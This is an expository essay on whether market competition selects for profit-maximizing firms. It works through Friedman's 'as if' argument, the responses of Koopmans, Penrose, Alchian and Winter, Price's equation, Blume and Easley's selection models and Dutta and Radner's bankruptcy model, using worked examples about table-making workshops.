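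Mäki also distinguishes two meanings of "as if". It can mean that a real force is at work and others are too weak to matter, as when a ball falls as if gravity were the only influence. Or it can mean that the supposed force does not exist, as when leaves grow as if they were seeking sunlight. If owners want profit and their other aims have little effect, the as-if claim about firms has the first meaning, and evidence about what owners want is relevant after all. If firms reach the most profitable position by habit or luck, the claim has the second meaning, and selection is the real cause that a theory should describe.

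Friedman's wording allows both meanings. Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, counted 173 uses of scare quotes in the essay's 41 pages, including around about half of its uses of "assumption". He argues that Friedman regarded economic models as ideal types, Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified concepts. That would explain why Friedman tolerated false assumptions, but economists still have to decide which problems a given model suits.

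Koopmans's objection applies only if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximize profits. The only way to escape it entirely is to give up that reason and rely on successful predictions, which Friedman had said were more important evidence. But the as-if claim is then only as strong as the record of those predictions, which Friedman did not document, and it gives little guidance on questions outside that record. Blume and Easley later confirmed Koopmans's concern in a formal model of competing firms.

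### What "as if" can predict

The as-if claim works best for changes that affect a whole industry in the same way. Friedman gave the example of a permanent increase in the federal cigarette tax. He expected that one could predict its effect on retail prices fairly well by assuming that cigarette companies were perfect competitors and all sold the same product, even though both assumptions were false.

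Suppose the workshops each make four tables a day out of habit and sell them for $43, and the government then imposes a tax of $5 a table. Once enough workshops have closed for the rest to cover their costs, the price will be $48. An economist who assumes that the workshops maximize profit would expect each to make three tables a day and the price to rise from $42 to $47. The economist would be wrong about how every workshop behaves and $1 too low on the price, but right that the price rises by $5.

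The as-if model can make a larger error when rent changes. If the workshops' rent falls from $40 a day to $20, the lowest possible average cost is $35, at two tables, so the model predicts that the price will fall by $7, from $42 to $35. If the workshops keep making four tables out of habit, their average cost and the price fall by only $5. Habit affects the result here because the lower rent, unlike the tax, changes the number of tables that minimizes average cost.

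Friedman recognized that a model could work for one problem and fail for another in the same industry. During the Second World War, the US government limited cigarette prices while the companies' costs rose. Perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes, but the companies produced substantially more. Friedman thought that each wanted to protect its market share and its brand's prestige, especially since a tax on excess profits passed much of the cost to the government.

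That example counts against treating the companies as perfect competitors, but not necessarily against treating them as profit maximizers. A company may accept lower profits during a war to earn more afterward. If economists see what a firm did before choosing the period over which it is supposed to maximize profits, they can reconcile almost any sacrifice with maximization. The as-if claim is testable only if they specify that period in advance.

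The as-if claim is much less reliable for a single firm. Friedman himself wrote that grouping firms into industries works for problems in which something affects them all alike, but not for problems that depend on how its effects differ between firms. An economist who begins with selection can ask whether the price of tables leaves a workshop enough profit for its owner to spend money on a moral principle. Assuming that every firm maximizes profit rules out such an owner.

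## How far does competition resemble natural selection?

Koopmans wanted economists to start from selection rather than maximization, so they need to know what selection among firms requires. In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) argue that Darwin's theory applies to any population, living or not, in which members vary, some do better than others, and the traits that distinguish them carry over from one period to the next.

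Firms clearly vary, and some grow while others close. It is less clear how they meet the third requirement, transmission, which means that a firm's way of working persists in the firm or spreads to other firms. Firms have no offspring and nothing exactly like a gene.

Hodgson and Knudsen propose that firms transmit habits and routines. They define a habit as a disposition to act in a certain way in certain situations, rather than the action itself, and it can go unused for years. When people copy behaviour that comes from another person's habit, they gradually form a similar habit.

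Copying between firms differs from heredity in two ways. First, a firm that improves a method can pass on the improvement, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles built up at work. Second, people can copy only the behaviour they see, not the reasons for it, whereas an organism passes on its genes directly. For example, if a workshop owner compares costs with prices every morning and usually decides to make three tables, a rival who copies the owner may learn only to make three tables.

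### Penrose's criticism

Edith Penrose, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, attacked Alchian's comparison with biology in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). She accepted that an analogy can enliven a dull analysis. But it can explain something only if the two things compared have enough in common, and she thought that firms and organisms did not. According to Levallois in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, her main reason was that people in firms act on purpose. An innovation is much easier to understand as somebody's attempt to do something than as a chance mutation, because calling it chance leaves it unexplained.

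Firms that plan carefully can still fail, so purpose does not rule out selection. *Economics and Biology* (2020), a blog post, quotes a stronger argument from Penrose about where competition comes from. Darwin observed that organisms tend to multiply geometrically while their numbers stay roughly constant, so many must die. But Penrose wrote that "there is nothing in the reproductive processes of firms" to ensure that people create more firms than can survive. Firms compete because people want to make money, and Penrose argued that an economist who assumes people act at random has given up that explanation.

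In the example of the table-making workshops, the price falls from $50 to $42 only because newcomers want a share of the profit. If people opened workshops without regard to profit, the price might stay at $50, and an owner could keep giving up profit indefinitely.

Penrose also objected that firms change their surroundings. According to Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization*, she observed that firms facing uncertainty often try to remove its cause. A workshop worried about the price of wood might buy a sawmill. That would change its rivals' costs, and they might then buy sawmills too. To predict which firms will survive, an economist would have to foresee all these reactions, and Penrose thought economists knew very little about them.

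Alchian replied in 1953. According to Levallois, he explained that an early draft had contained no biology and that he had added the comparison because readers thought it would help. *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (Garcia Gojon, 2023) reports that Penrose had also argued that anyone who could predict which firms would survive would know how to make a profit. Alchian answered that knowing what survival requires is different from knowing how a particular firm can achieve it. For example, an economist may know that workshops with fewer workers will do better after a wage rise without knowing how to run one.

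These were good answers to the complaints about biology and prediction, but they did not explain where competition comes from. In her rejoinder the same year, Penrose called intense competition a deus ex machina in Alchian's theory, meaning that he had brought it in from outside to make the theory work.

Penrose was right that the theory needs a source of competitive pressure, but fairly little purposeful behavior may be enough to supply it. If some newcomers look for profitable trades, they can bring the price down to $42 even if every existing table maker acts out of habit. Firms that routinely spend their profits on expansion would have the same effect.

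Penrose also had a political concern. She wrote that leaving the development of firms to the laws of nature gave that development an aura of "naturalness" and even inevitability, and drew attention away from ethics and public policy. In a footnote, she quoted John D. Rockefeller's description of the growth of a large business as "merely a survival of the fittest". Her concern is a reason not to treat the outcome of competition as beyond anyone's control, though it does not show that selection is weak. Levallois adds that Penrose became much less hostile to evolutionary thinking later in life.

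### Rules and actions

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his Yale doctoral dissertation, which he published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He built simple formal models of an industry to find out when selection would favour profit maximizers. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he wrote that the answer had depended on several important assumptions that Friedman did not mention.

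Winter distinguished a firm's actions from the rules that produce them, such as its rules for setting prices or deciding how much to invest. Selection takes time, so it can favour a profitable action only if the firms that take it tend to repeat it.

Suppose 1,000 workshops each choose at random every day how many tables to make, from one to five. On the first day, about 200 make three, the most profitable number at a price of $42. Even if all the others closed that night, only about 40 of the remaining 200 would make three tables the next day. The proportion would still be one in five, because the survivors' success didn't come from any lasting feature.

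Alchian's travellers from Chicago chose their roads at random, but each then stayed on the same road. His example therefore included transmission, though he did not say so.

Repeating a successful action also does not guarantee the best result. Garcia Gojon describes two firms that each use one or both of two inputs and make one or both of two products. If they choose at random, they both earn the maximum profit in 9 of the 81 possible combinations, or 11 per cent. Suppose firms that cover their costs then repeat their choices, while newcomers that choose at random replace firms that make losses. Both firms end up earning the maximum in only about 16 per cent of cases, because they stop searching as soon as they break even.

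Luck can also last long enough to be mistaken for a good rule. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue, describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on both skill and luck. The luck partly carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Over time, very good results reflect luck more than skill, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

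### When different rules produce the same action

In the model Tokumaru describes, firms follow different rules, and at least some follow the profit-maximizing one. Profitable firms reinvest and grow, firms that lose money shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The industry stops changing when every remaining firm breaks even, a state Winter called a selection equilibrium. Even then, some survivors may not be profit maximizers but may follow other rules that happen to produce the most profitable action at the current price.

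For example, one workshop decides how many tables to make by comparing marginal cost with the price, while another always makes three. When tables sell for $42, both workshops make three and break even, so selection cannot favour either.

Suppose that their rent falls from $40 a day to $20. Rent does not affect marginal cost, so both workshops still make three tables as long as the price is $42, and each earns $20 a day. They behave differently only once newcomers have brought the price down to $35. The calculating owner then makes two tables and breaks even, while the owner who always makes three loses $1 a day. If the price had stayed at $42 for a month, that owner would have earned $600, enough to cover 600 days of losses. The workshop may well survive if the rent rises again before the money runs out.

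Winter argued that selection removes such firms only if conditions change enough to expose them and then stay changed long enough. He was quite unsure whether this happens.

The same reasoning applies to an owner who calculates carefully but refuses on principle to make more than three tables a day. With rent at $40 and a price of $50, the principle costs $4 a day, but the workshop still earns $24. If the price falls to $42, the principle costs nothing. But if the rent rose to $80, making four tables a day would give the lowest cost per table, and free entry would bring the price to $53. The owner would then lose $7 a day. How long a costly principle can last therefore depends on the conditions the firm actually faces, as well as on how much profit the principle might cost.

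### Growth and new entrants

A second assumption is that success leads to growth. An organism that leaves more offspring has, by definition, reproduced more successfully, but a profitable firm need not get any bigger. Selection favours profit only to the extent that firms turn it into growth. Suppose one workshop earns $3 a day, which its owner spends on holidays, while another earns $1 a day and puts all of it into new equipment. The second will grow and the first will not, so the less profitable way of working will become more common.

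Growth can also remove the advantage that caused it. Winter considered an industry in which no firm follows the best rule, but a few happen to take the most profitable action. As these firms expand, they may change the prices of what they buy. For instance, a workshop may earn more than its rivals by making tables from a sawmill's cheap offcuts. As it grows and needs many more offcuts, their price may rise until the workshop is no more profitable than its rivals.

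New firms can offset selection by bringing back an unprofitable practice as fast as the firms that follow it close. Suppose that an industry has 300 workshops that make three tables a day and break even at a price of $42. Every year, another 50 open, make four tables a day, lose money, and close after two years. After the first two years, about 100 of the industry's 400 workshops are losing money at any time. If the newcomers arrived faster, they could become the majority.

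Entry can also help selection. If every workshop in an industry makes four tables and the price is $43, a newcomer may be the first to try making three. But people starting a firm may copy the most familiar method rather than the most profitable one, so the effect of entry depends on what newcomers do.

### What counts as maximizing?

In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) re-examined Winter's conditions using later work on evolution. He also argued that the meaning of maximizing behaviour in an evolutionary setting is neither obvious nor straightforward.

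According to Tokumaru, the profit-maximizing firms in a simulation that Ulrich Witt published in 1986 were the most profitable but survived less well than firms that followed adaptive rules. The maximizers stayed close to the ideal size for current demand, so they had little to spare when demand changed unexpectedly.

One could conclude that selection favoured firms that did not maximize profit, or that the rule-followers did maximize it, over a longer period, by keeping something in reserve. As with the wartime cigarette companies, an economist can make either description fit by choosing the period after seeing the results.

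This complicates each of Winter's conditions. A firm that maximizes each day's profit has a lasting rule, but the rule may lead it to sell spare equipment it will need next year. A firm that maximizes profit does not grow if it pays all of that profit to its owners. Newcomers that lose money for two years may be failing, or they may be investing sensibly in later returns.

### Separating selection from adjustment

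A practice can become less common even if no firm that has it shrinks or closes, because firms may give it up. In 1970 George Price, an American chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation that separates the two kinds of change:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is how much a firm uses a practice, and w is the firm's size at the end of the year divided by its size at the start. A bar and E both mean the industry average, weighted by firms' size at the start of the year. Δz is the change in a firm's own z, and Δz̄ is the change in the industry average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is negative if firms that use the practice more tend to grow more slowly.

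The first term therefore measures selection. The second measures adjustment, and is zero if every firm carries its practice unchanged into the next year.

The equation follows from the definition of an average. At the end of the year, the average level of the practice is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, because firms that have grown now count for more. Subtracting z̄, the average at the start, gives the equation's two terms, because Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄.

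Two hypothetical firms are the same size. One lacks a costly practice, and the other has it in full but cuts it by 5 per cent during the year.

| | Firm without the practice | Firm with the practice | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Practice at the start (z) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Growth (w) | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Size at the end | 110 | 108 | 109 |
| Practice at the end | 0 | 0.95 | 0.471 |

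The average of wz is 0.54 and w̄z̄ is 0.545, so the covariance is −0.005. Dividing it by w̄, which is 1.09, gives a selection term of about −0.005. In the adjustment term, wΔz is zero for the first firm and 1.08 × −0.05 = −0.054 for the second. The average is −0.027, and dividing it by 1.09 gives about −0.025. The average level of the practice therefore falls by about 0.029, and adjustment accounts for 84 per cent of the fall.

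The difference matters more over longer periods. If the second firm never cut the practice and both firms kept growing at these rates, selection would take about 60 years to reduce the industry average from 0.5 to 0.25. If both firms grew equally fast but the second kept cutting the practice by 5 per cent a year, the same fall would take less than 14 years. These growth rates are invented, and only evidence from real industries can show how large each part usually is.

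Competition can be important even when the adjustment term is large. The second firm may have cut the practice because its owner saw a rival growing faster, or because investors complained. The selection term can also be negative even if the practice did not slow the firm's growth. The practice might have cost nothing, and the firm might have grown slowly because demand in its town was weak.

The split between adjustment and selection also depends on what one counts as a firm. If a company has two workshops and closes the one that uses a particular practice, an economist who treats the company as the unit will record adjustment, while one who treats each workshop as a unit will record selection.

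In this form, the equation covers only firms that existed at the start of the year. A new firm of size 13 that fully used the practice would bring the industry average back to just over 0.5, although it would make up less than 6 per cent of the industry.

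## When do profit maximizers take over a market?

Price's equation can measure selection over a year, but it cannot predict where selection will lead. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, economists at Cornell University, studied the long run in a model of a whole economy. Their 2002 paper separates two claims that defenders of the selection argument usually make together. The first is that firms that do not maximize profit shrink until they no longer matter. The second is that the economy then has the same prices and output as the textbook model, in which every firm has maximized profit all along. Blume and Easley proved the first claim, under certain conditions, for firms that have to pay for their own growth. They also showed that the second can be false even when the first is true, as Koopmans had suspected.

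In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley describe an earlier model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter that supported both claims. The model held prices fixed and gave every firm the same technology, so one rule for running a firm was always the most profitable, and firms that used it outgrew the rest. But Nelson and Winter pointed out in 1982 that a change in market conditions might change which rule earned the most. In the workshop example, making four tables a day earns more than making three at a price of $50, but less at $42. Winter had already noted that firms can cause such a change by growing, so a model has to let prices respond to their growth.

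### Growth out of revenue

In Blume and Easley's model, workers supply a fixed quantity of inputs in every period. Firms buy inputs one period before they sell the output, and they can't borrow or take outside investment. Each firm has one owner, who consumes part of its revenue and spends the rest on the next period's inputs. Everybody foresees prices correctly. Nothing is random, so the model leaves out firms that go bankrupt through bad luck.

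Each firm follows a fixed rule for choosing inputs and outputs. A profit maximizer gets the most revenue it can from the money available, while other firms may follow any feasible rule. A firm's growth then depends on two numbers:

capital next period = reinvestment rate × return × capital this period

The return is the revenue per dollar spent on inputs, and the reinvestment rate is the share of revenue the owner puts back into the firm.

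Suppose two workshops each start with $1,000. One turns every dollar into $1.10 of sales. The other makes $1.08 because it spends a little on its owner's moral principle. If both owners reinvest the same share of revenue, the principled workshop shrinks by about 1.8 per cent a period relative to its rival. It is half its rival's size after about 38 periods and 16 per cent after 100.

The principled workshop sells its tables for more than they cost throughout this decline. It loses ground because the supply of wood and labour is limited. As its rival expands, they become more expensive, and the principled workshop can afford less and less of them. When Blume and Easley write that a firm vanishes, they mean that its share of all capital tends to zero, not that it closes on a particular day.

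If the principled owner reinvests 97 per cent of revenue and the rival only 95 per cent, the principled workshop's capital grows by a factor of 1.0476 a period (0.97 × 1.08) and the rival's by 1.045 (0.95 × 1.10). The less profitable firm now gains on its rival, though it would take about 280 periods to double its relative size. The principled workshop would keep pace by reinvesting just under 96.8 per cent. An owner who reinvested all revenue could keep pace with a profit of 4.5 per cent on capital, less than half the rival's 10 per cent.

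### Who survives

Blume and Easley's theorem replaces these fixed reinvestment rates with owners who decide for themselves how much to reinvest. Their patience is measured by a discount factor, β. An owner with a β of 0.95 values a given amount of satisfaction next period at 95 per cent of the same satisfaction now. Let R be the return on the last dollar that an owner puts into the firm. If we multiply together the values of

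(β × R for owner k) / (β × R for owner h)

for every period, and the product tends to zero as time goes on, then k's consumption and k's share of capital also tend to zero.

The proof depends on how owners divide revenue between spending and reinvestment. At the best division, spending an extra dollar now gives the owner as much satisfaction as reinvesting it and spending the proceeds next period, after allowing for impatience. If βR is persistently lower for k than for h, this can hold for both owners only if the value of an extra dollar to k, relative to its value to h, grows without limit. The economy's limited inputs put a ceiling on h's consumption, so the value of an extra dollar to h cannot fall to zero. Its value to k must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if k's consumption falls towards zero.

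In this model, k declines because an owner whose firm offers a poor return does best to choose to spend more now and have less later. But the theorem assumes that owners correctly forecast what another dollar in the firm will earn.

For a profit maximizer to displace a rival whose owner is equally patient, three conditions are enough:

- The rival's return on an extra dollar does not rise as it gets bigger.
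- The maximizer would never earn less than the rival from the same amount of capital.
- The maximizer would earn more by at least some fixed proportion, again and again without end.

The last condition is a precise version of Winter's point that selection cannot remove a bad rule unless situations in which the rule does badly keep arising. A principle that cost a workshop money for ten years and nothing afterwards would shrink the workshop but not eliminate it.

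The two firms can be in different industries, since they compete for inputs. But a firm that is the only producer of a good cannot disappear in this model, however badly its owner runs it. If it shrank towards nothing, the price of its product and its return would both rise without limit.

A profit maximizer will also vanish if its owner is impatient enough and a rival's return is only slightly lower. Between two maximizers with similar long-run returns, the firm with the more patient owner takes over. The first claim is therefore safe only if owners are equally patient, or if more profitable firms happen to have more patient owners.

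### A market that never settles

Blume and Easley tested the second claim under conditions that favour the selection argument. They assumed that all owners were equally patient and that at least one profit maximizer used each available technology. They proved that if firms' shares of capital settle down, the result is a textbook competitive equilibrium when either every technology is still in use or the shares return to the same levels after any small disturbance.

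Without such a condition, an economy can keep using inferior technology. Someone who knows the best technology but starts with no capital can never produce anything, because no one can lend to a firm. The economy may also never reach a stable state.

Their first example has two goods, x and y, and two profit-maximizing firms. From one unit of input, Firm 1 makes 1 unit of x and 0.1 units of y, while Firm 2 makes 0.001 units of x and 1 unit of y. The outcome depends on how sharply prices respond to output. In the model, when the quantity of x rises by 1 per cent relative to y, the relative price of x falls by 1 − ρ per cent, where ρ describes consumers' tastes. The fall is larger when people are less willing to replace one good with the other.

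If it is less than about 2.5 per cent, the firms settle at the textbook equilibrium. If it is larger, they overshoot. When Firm 1 has too much capital, it makes so much x that the price collapses and the firm takes a heavy loss. It can then buy few inputs, so x becomes scarce, its price soars, and Firm 1 earns enough to overshoot again.

When the response is between about 2.5 and 3.2 per cent, each firm's capital alternates between two levels. Between about 3.2 and 3.4 per cent, it repeats every four periods, and sufficiently strong responses make it chaotic. At a response of 4 per cent, Firm 1 would hold about 53 per cent of all capital in the textbook equilibrium. But if each firm starts with half the capital, Firm 1's shares in the model are 50, 61, 39, 84, 36, 88 and 43 per cent in the first seven periods.

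Neither firm wastes inputs, but the economy never makes the mix of goods that people want. The owners can foresee each loss, but they reinvest anyway because they have nowhere else to put their money.

### How efficient firms can vanish

The second example raises Firm 2's output of x from 0.001 to 0.05 units per unit of input and adds two inferior firms. From each unit of input, Firm 3 makes 0.9 units of x and 0.15 of y, and Firm 4 makes 0.3 of x and 0.7 of y. Firms 1 and 2 together could always produce more than either of them from the same input. For example, if Firm 1 used a third of a unit of input and Firm 2 used the other two thirds, they would make 0.37 units of x and 0.7 of y, which is more x than Firm 4 makes and just as much y. In the textbook equilibrium, only Firms 1 and 2 operate.

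Selection produces that equilibrium as long as the price response is below about 2.7 per cent. Above that, the economy begins to alternate between two states, and at about 2.8 per cent Firm 4 starts to survive. Firm 2 disappears at about 6.2 per cent, and Firm 3 starts to survive at about 7.3 per cent. Above about 8.6 per cent, only the inefficient Firms 3 and 4 are left.

This happens because a firm's long-run growth depends on its returns multiplied together, not on their average. A firm that grows by 60 per cent and then shrinks by 40 per cent ends up 4 per cent smaller, even though its average change is a 10 per cent gain. The table applies the model's equations to a price response of 9 per cent, after Firms 3 and 4 have taken over. The figures for Firms 1 and 2 show how each would do if it re-entered the market with very little capital.

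| | Output from one unit of input | Growth when x is scarce | Growth when y is scarce | Growth over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 1 of x, 0.1 of y | ×2.01 | ×0.49 | ×0.99 |
| Firm 2 | 0.05 of x, 1 of y | ×0.31 | ×1.81 | ×0.56 |
| Firm 3 | 0.9 of x, 0.15 of y | ×1.82 | ×0.55 | ×1.00 |
| Firm 4 | 0.3 of x, 0.7 of y | ×0.74 | ×1.35 | ×1.00 |

Firm 1 has the highest average growth factor, 1.25, and Firm 2's is slightly higher than Firm 4's. Both efficient firms still shrink over the full cycle because they lose more in bad periods than they gain in good ones.

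If Firms 1 and 2 merged, they could move money between the two technologies. Blume and Easley point out that Firms 3 and 4 would then vanish. At the prices used for the table, a merged firm that put a third of its capital into Firm 1's technology and two thirds into Firm 2's would grow by about 20 per cent over the two periods.

Alchian had warned that selection cannot make a method common if nobody tries it. In this example, the efficient method can fail even when somebody does try it. Blume and Easley considered an economy in which only Firms 3 and 4 exist and prices respond so strongly that capital goes through a four-period cycle. An entrepreneur then discovers Firm 1's technology but loses everything, even after starting with a third of the economy's capital.

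Firms 3 and 4 need not maximize profit in this example, so non-maximizers can drive out maximizers. This does not contradict the theorem, which compares a maximizer with a firm that would never earn more from the same capital; here, Firm 4 earns more than Firm 1 when y is scarce, and more than Firm 2 when x is scarce. For the argument about costly principles, the safest conclusion is therefore that if two firms have the same technology and equally patient owners, and one keeps giving up part of its return, that firm will vanish. The model does not support this conclusion for firms that make different things in different ways.

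These examples prove that selection can fail to produce the textbook outcome, but not that it often fails. The two goods make up everything people consume, and a price response of 9 per cent means people will barely substitute one for the other. Nobody can store goods or cash from one period to the next, though storage might dampen the swings. The milder failure, in which one inefficient firm survives, needs a much weaker response, but still one strong enough to keep the economy from settling.

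Blume and Easley doubted that letting firms adjust in the model would change their answers. If each firm is tied to its own technology, selection could still divide capital badly between Firms 1 and 2, even if firms learned to maximize profit. But if Firm 1 could copy Firm 2's methods and use both, it would have the same advantages as the merged firm, so imitation could fix this particular failure.

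### A model in which selection works

Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, reached a much more favourable result with firms that make no decisions. One firm enters the industry each period, whether or not there are profits to be made, and draws an output at random that it never changes. It leaves when its accumulated profits fall below zero. Each firm sells a slightly different product and has its own costs and demand.

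Luo proved that if firms are small enough compared with the market and entry is cheap enough, the firms that survive after a long enough time are very likely to be those whose random output is close to the most profitable one. The industry also ends up close to the textbook equilibrium for monopolistic competition. Selection is stricter than in the as-if claim. Many firms that happen to produce their most profitable output also disappear, because survivors must combine the best technology with the most favourable demand.

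Luo's result probably differs from Blume and Easley's for two reasons. Luo's firms never grow, so a run of high profits cannot make one large enough to disrupt the market. New firms of every kind also keep entering, so the industry is not limited to the methods it began with. Luo's result is essentially Enke's argument with the missing conditions added, including that some firm must try the best method. The outcome may take an extremely long time to arrive, because Luo proves only that it holds from some date onward.

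### When firms can raise money from investors

Friedman acknowledged that a firm losing resources could survive if it got money from outside. Blume and Easley therefore added a market in which people can make loans and invest in any firm.

If all investors forecast correctly, they never fund a firm that fails to maximize profit, so the market is in the textbook equilibrium from the first day. Blume and Easley did not think this supported the selection argument, because the investors' knowledge produces the outcome without any selection.

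An unprofitable firm can operate only if some investors are mistaken about it. Selection then acts on the investors, since the firm lasts as long as its backers have money. Competition therefore removes such firms only if mistaken investors lose their wealth, and in one of Blume and Easley's examples they do not.

The example adds an inferior firm to the economy with Firms 1 and 2 and a price response of 4 per cent. The inferior firm makes only 80 per cent as much as Firm 2 from the same input. One of the two investors always puts 87.5 per cent of savings into Firm 1 and the rest into the inferior firm. The other expects the prices that would prevail if everybody forecast correctly. At those prices Firms 1 and 2 are equally good investments, so this investor will accept any split between them. Blume and Easley chose a rule that makes the split depend on the investor's wealth.

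The mistaken investor's wealth shrinks to nothing only if the better-informed investor starts with more than about 99.94 per cent of all wealth. Otherwise both can survive, with the better-informed investor's share of wealth fluctuating between roughly 38 and 71 per cent. The inferior firm then still receives about 4 to 8 per cent of all investment.

The mistaken investor survives because the better-informed investor also makes mistakes. The better-informed investor's forecasts would be right if everyone forecast correctly, but they are wrong in this economy. That investor therefore puts too little into Firm 1, so x is scarce and Firm 1 earns a high return. The mistaken investor has most of their money in Firm 1 and gains more there than the inferior firm loses.

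The result depends on the rule that Blume and Easley chose for dividing the money. They reported that other rules of the same general form can lead the economy to the textbook equilibrium from any starting point. They showed that both this outcome and the cycles are possible, but not which is typical.

An investor who always forecast correctly, whatever other people did, would do better. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, such an investor gradually takes over from one who backs only non-maximizing firms, if they are equally patient and have a particular attitude to risk. But this investor needs to know an implausible amount. If somebody else moves all their money from one firm to another every thirteenth period, the perfect forecaster has to anticipate the move and offset it exactly. Blume and Easley thought that assuming such an investor exists leaves open the main question of where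 that knowledge would come from.

In *Are inefficient entrepreneurs driven out of the market?*, Beker (2004) used another model with limited financial markets to show that entrepreneurs with inefficient technologies can drive out those with efficient ones. Access to finance therefore makes firms' survival depend on what investors believe and how much they save, so money may not reach the best firms.

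### Do investors with wrong beliefs lose their money?

Economists have studied this question mostly without firms, using markets in which people trade financial claims. The answer depends heavily on whether markets are complete, meaning people can trade a claim on every possible future event. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that in complete markets, only investors' patience (their discount factors) and beliefs determine who survives. Among equally patient investors, those with the most accurate beliefs survive, because the others sell them claims on events that are more likely than the sellers think.

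Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, give a simple formula for the speed of this process when investors put all their wealth back into the market and divide it in fixed proportions. Let q be the true probability of each event and α the share of wealth that an investor bets on it. Compared with somebody who bets according to the true probabilities, the investor's wealth shrinks in the long run at an average rate of

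Σ q × log(q/α)

where the sum covers all possible events. Suppose that each period's outcome depends on a fair coin, and an investor bets 55 per cent on heads and 45 per cent on tails. The rate is about 0.5 per cent a period, so the investor's relative wealth typically halves in about 138 periods. If the investor bets 51 per cent on heads, halving takes nearly 3,500 periods. Reducing the error to a fifth makes selection 25 times slower.

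Easley and colleagues found that an investor whose errors shrink over time can still lose their entire share of the market's wealth to a rival who learns faster. Both this finding and the formula assume complete markets.

Small errors can therefore last a long time. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) reports calibrations in which investors with wrong beliefs eventually lose out, but the process is "excessively slow". If investors' preferences also differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay far from the truth can come to dominate the market.

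Blume and Easley's result also assumes standard preferences, in which one number sets both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to shift consumption between periods. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, let the two vary separately. In his model, for broad ranges of plausible values, investors with less accurate beliefs survived alongside better-informed ones or took over the market.

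When markets are incomplete, saving can keep mistaken investors from being driven out of the market, just as reinvestment can keep a workshop growing when it gives up some profit on principle. Blume and Easley describe investors who are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Better-informed investors see that the asset is overpriced, so they sensibly spend more of their wealth now and save less. The optimists keep saving, so their share of wealth grows.

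## Which firms survive when any firm can go bankrupt?

Blume and Easley's model of firms that pay for their own growth leaves out bad luck. Dutta and Radner (1999) added it in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm that maximizes profit is certain to go bankrupt eventually, while some firms that give up profit may last forever. If people keep founding both kinds of firm, then after a long enough time nearly all the surviving firms will be ones that did not maximize profit.

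### The chance of never running out

Each firm holds a reserve of money. Earnings add to the reserve, or reduce it when they are negative, and payouts to the owner and investors reduce it. The firm closes for good when the reserve reaches zero. Its earnings average m a year but fluctuate with variance s, and luck in one year does not affect the next. If the firm starts with a reserve of y and pays out a constant amount c each year, less than m, the chance that it never closes is

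1 − exp(−2(m − c)y/s)

The chance of ruin takes an exponential form because a firm's future gains and losses don't depend on its past ones. To lose $10,000, a firm must first lose $5,000 and then lose another $5,000, so the chance of ever losing $10,000 is the square of the chance of ever losing $5,000. Each extra dollar of reserve therefore cuts the chance of ruin by the same proportion, so the chance is exp(−ky) for some number k. The chance of ruin now must also equal the average chance of ruin an instant later, which requires k²s/2 = k(m − c), so k is 2(m − c)/s.

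Suppose a workshop earns $2,000 a year on average and pays out $1,000. Measured in thousands of dollars, m − c is 1, and suppose the variance is 10. Earnings then typically miss their average by about $3,200, and the workshop makes a loss in roughly one year out of four. It has a 63 per cent chance of lasting forever with a reserve of $5,000, and a 95 per cent chance with $15,000.

The danger is greatest in the early years, because if a firm survives them, its reserve tends to grow by $1,000 a year. If a workshop paid out the full $2,000, its reserve would not tend to grow, and it would be certain to fail eventually, just as Alchian's coin-tossing Parisians are certain to be level again eventually.

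The formula treats every dollar that leaves the firm the same way. If the owner of the workshop with $15,000 spends $500 a year on a moral principle and takes $500 less in payouts, the chance of survival is still 95 per cent. If the owner still takes the full $1,000, the chance falls to 78 per cent, unless the spending also makes earnings steadier. So the model favours owners who leave money in the firm, not owners who spend it on something other than profit.

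### Why a profit maximizer is certain to fail

Dutta and Radner defined profit as a firm's expected discounted payouts to investors, so a dollar counts only when the firm pays it out, and counts for less the later that happens. They chose this definition because firms can keep their earnings. If profit meant total discounted earnings, the best policy would be never to pay anything out, since that keeps the firm going longest, and investors would get nothing.

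Keeping a dollar in the reserve delays a payout but makes bankruptcy less likely. That protection is worth a lot when the reserve is nearly empty and very little when it is large. At some level, b*, the last dollar is worth as much inside the firm as outside. The most profitable policy is to pay out only the amount above b*.

When the firm cannot change m or s, the best ceiling is

b* = 2 ln(λ/θ)/(θ + λ)

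where θ and −λ are the two solutions of ½sx² + mx − r = 0, and r is the interest rate. For the workshop, with interest at 5 per cent, θ is 0.0236 and λ is 0.4236, so the ceiling is about $12,900. Under this policy, a dollar added to an almost empty reserve raises expected discounted payouts by about $13. With $5,000 in the reserve, another dollar adds $2.29, and at the ceiling it adds exactly $1.

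The firm is certain to fail eventually because its reserve has a ceiling. However well the firm has done, it never has more than $12,900 to absorb losses, and there is always some chance that a run of losses will use all of it before the reserve recovers. For the workshop, this chance is about 5 per cent a decade. About 62 in 100 such workshops would last a century, and fewer than 1 in 100 would last a thousand years.

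The next table applies the model's formulas to workshops that start with $12,900 and use different ceilings.

| Ceiling on the reserve | Expected discounted payouts | Expected life |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $37,700 | 62 years |
| $12,900 | $40,000 | 211 years |
| $15,000 | $39,300 | 495 years |
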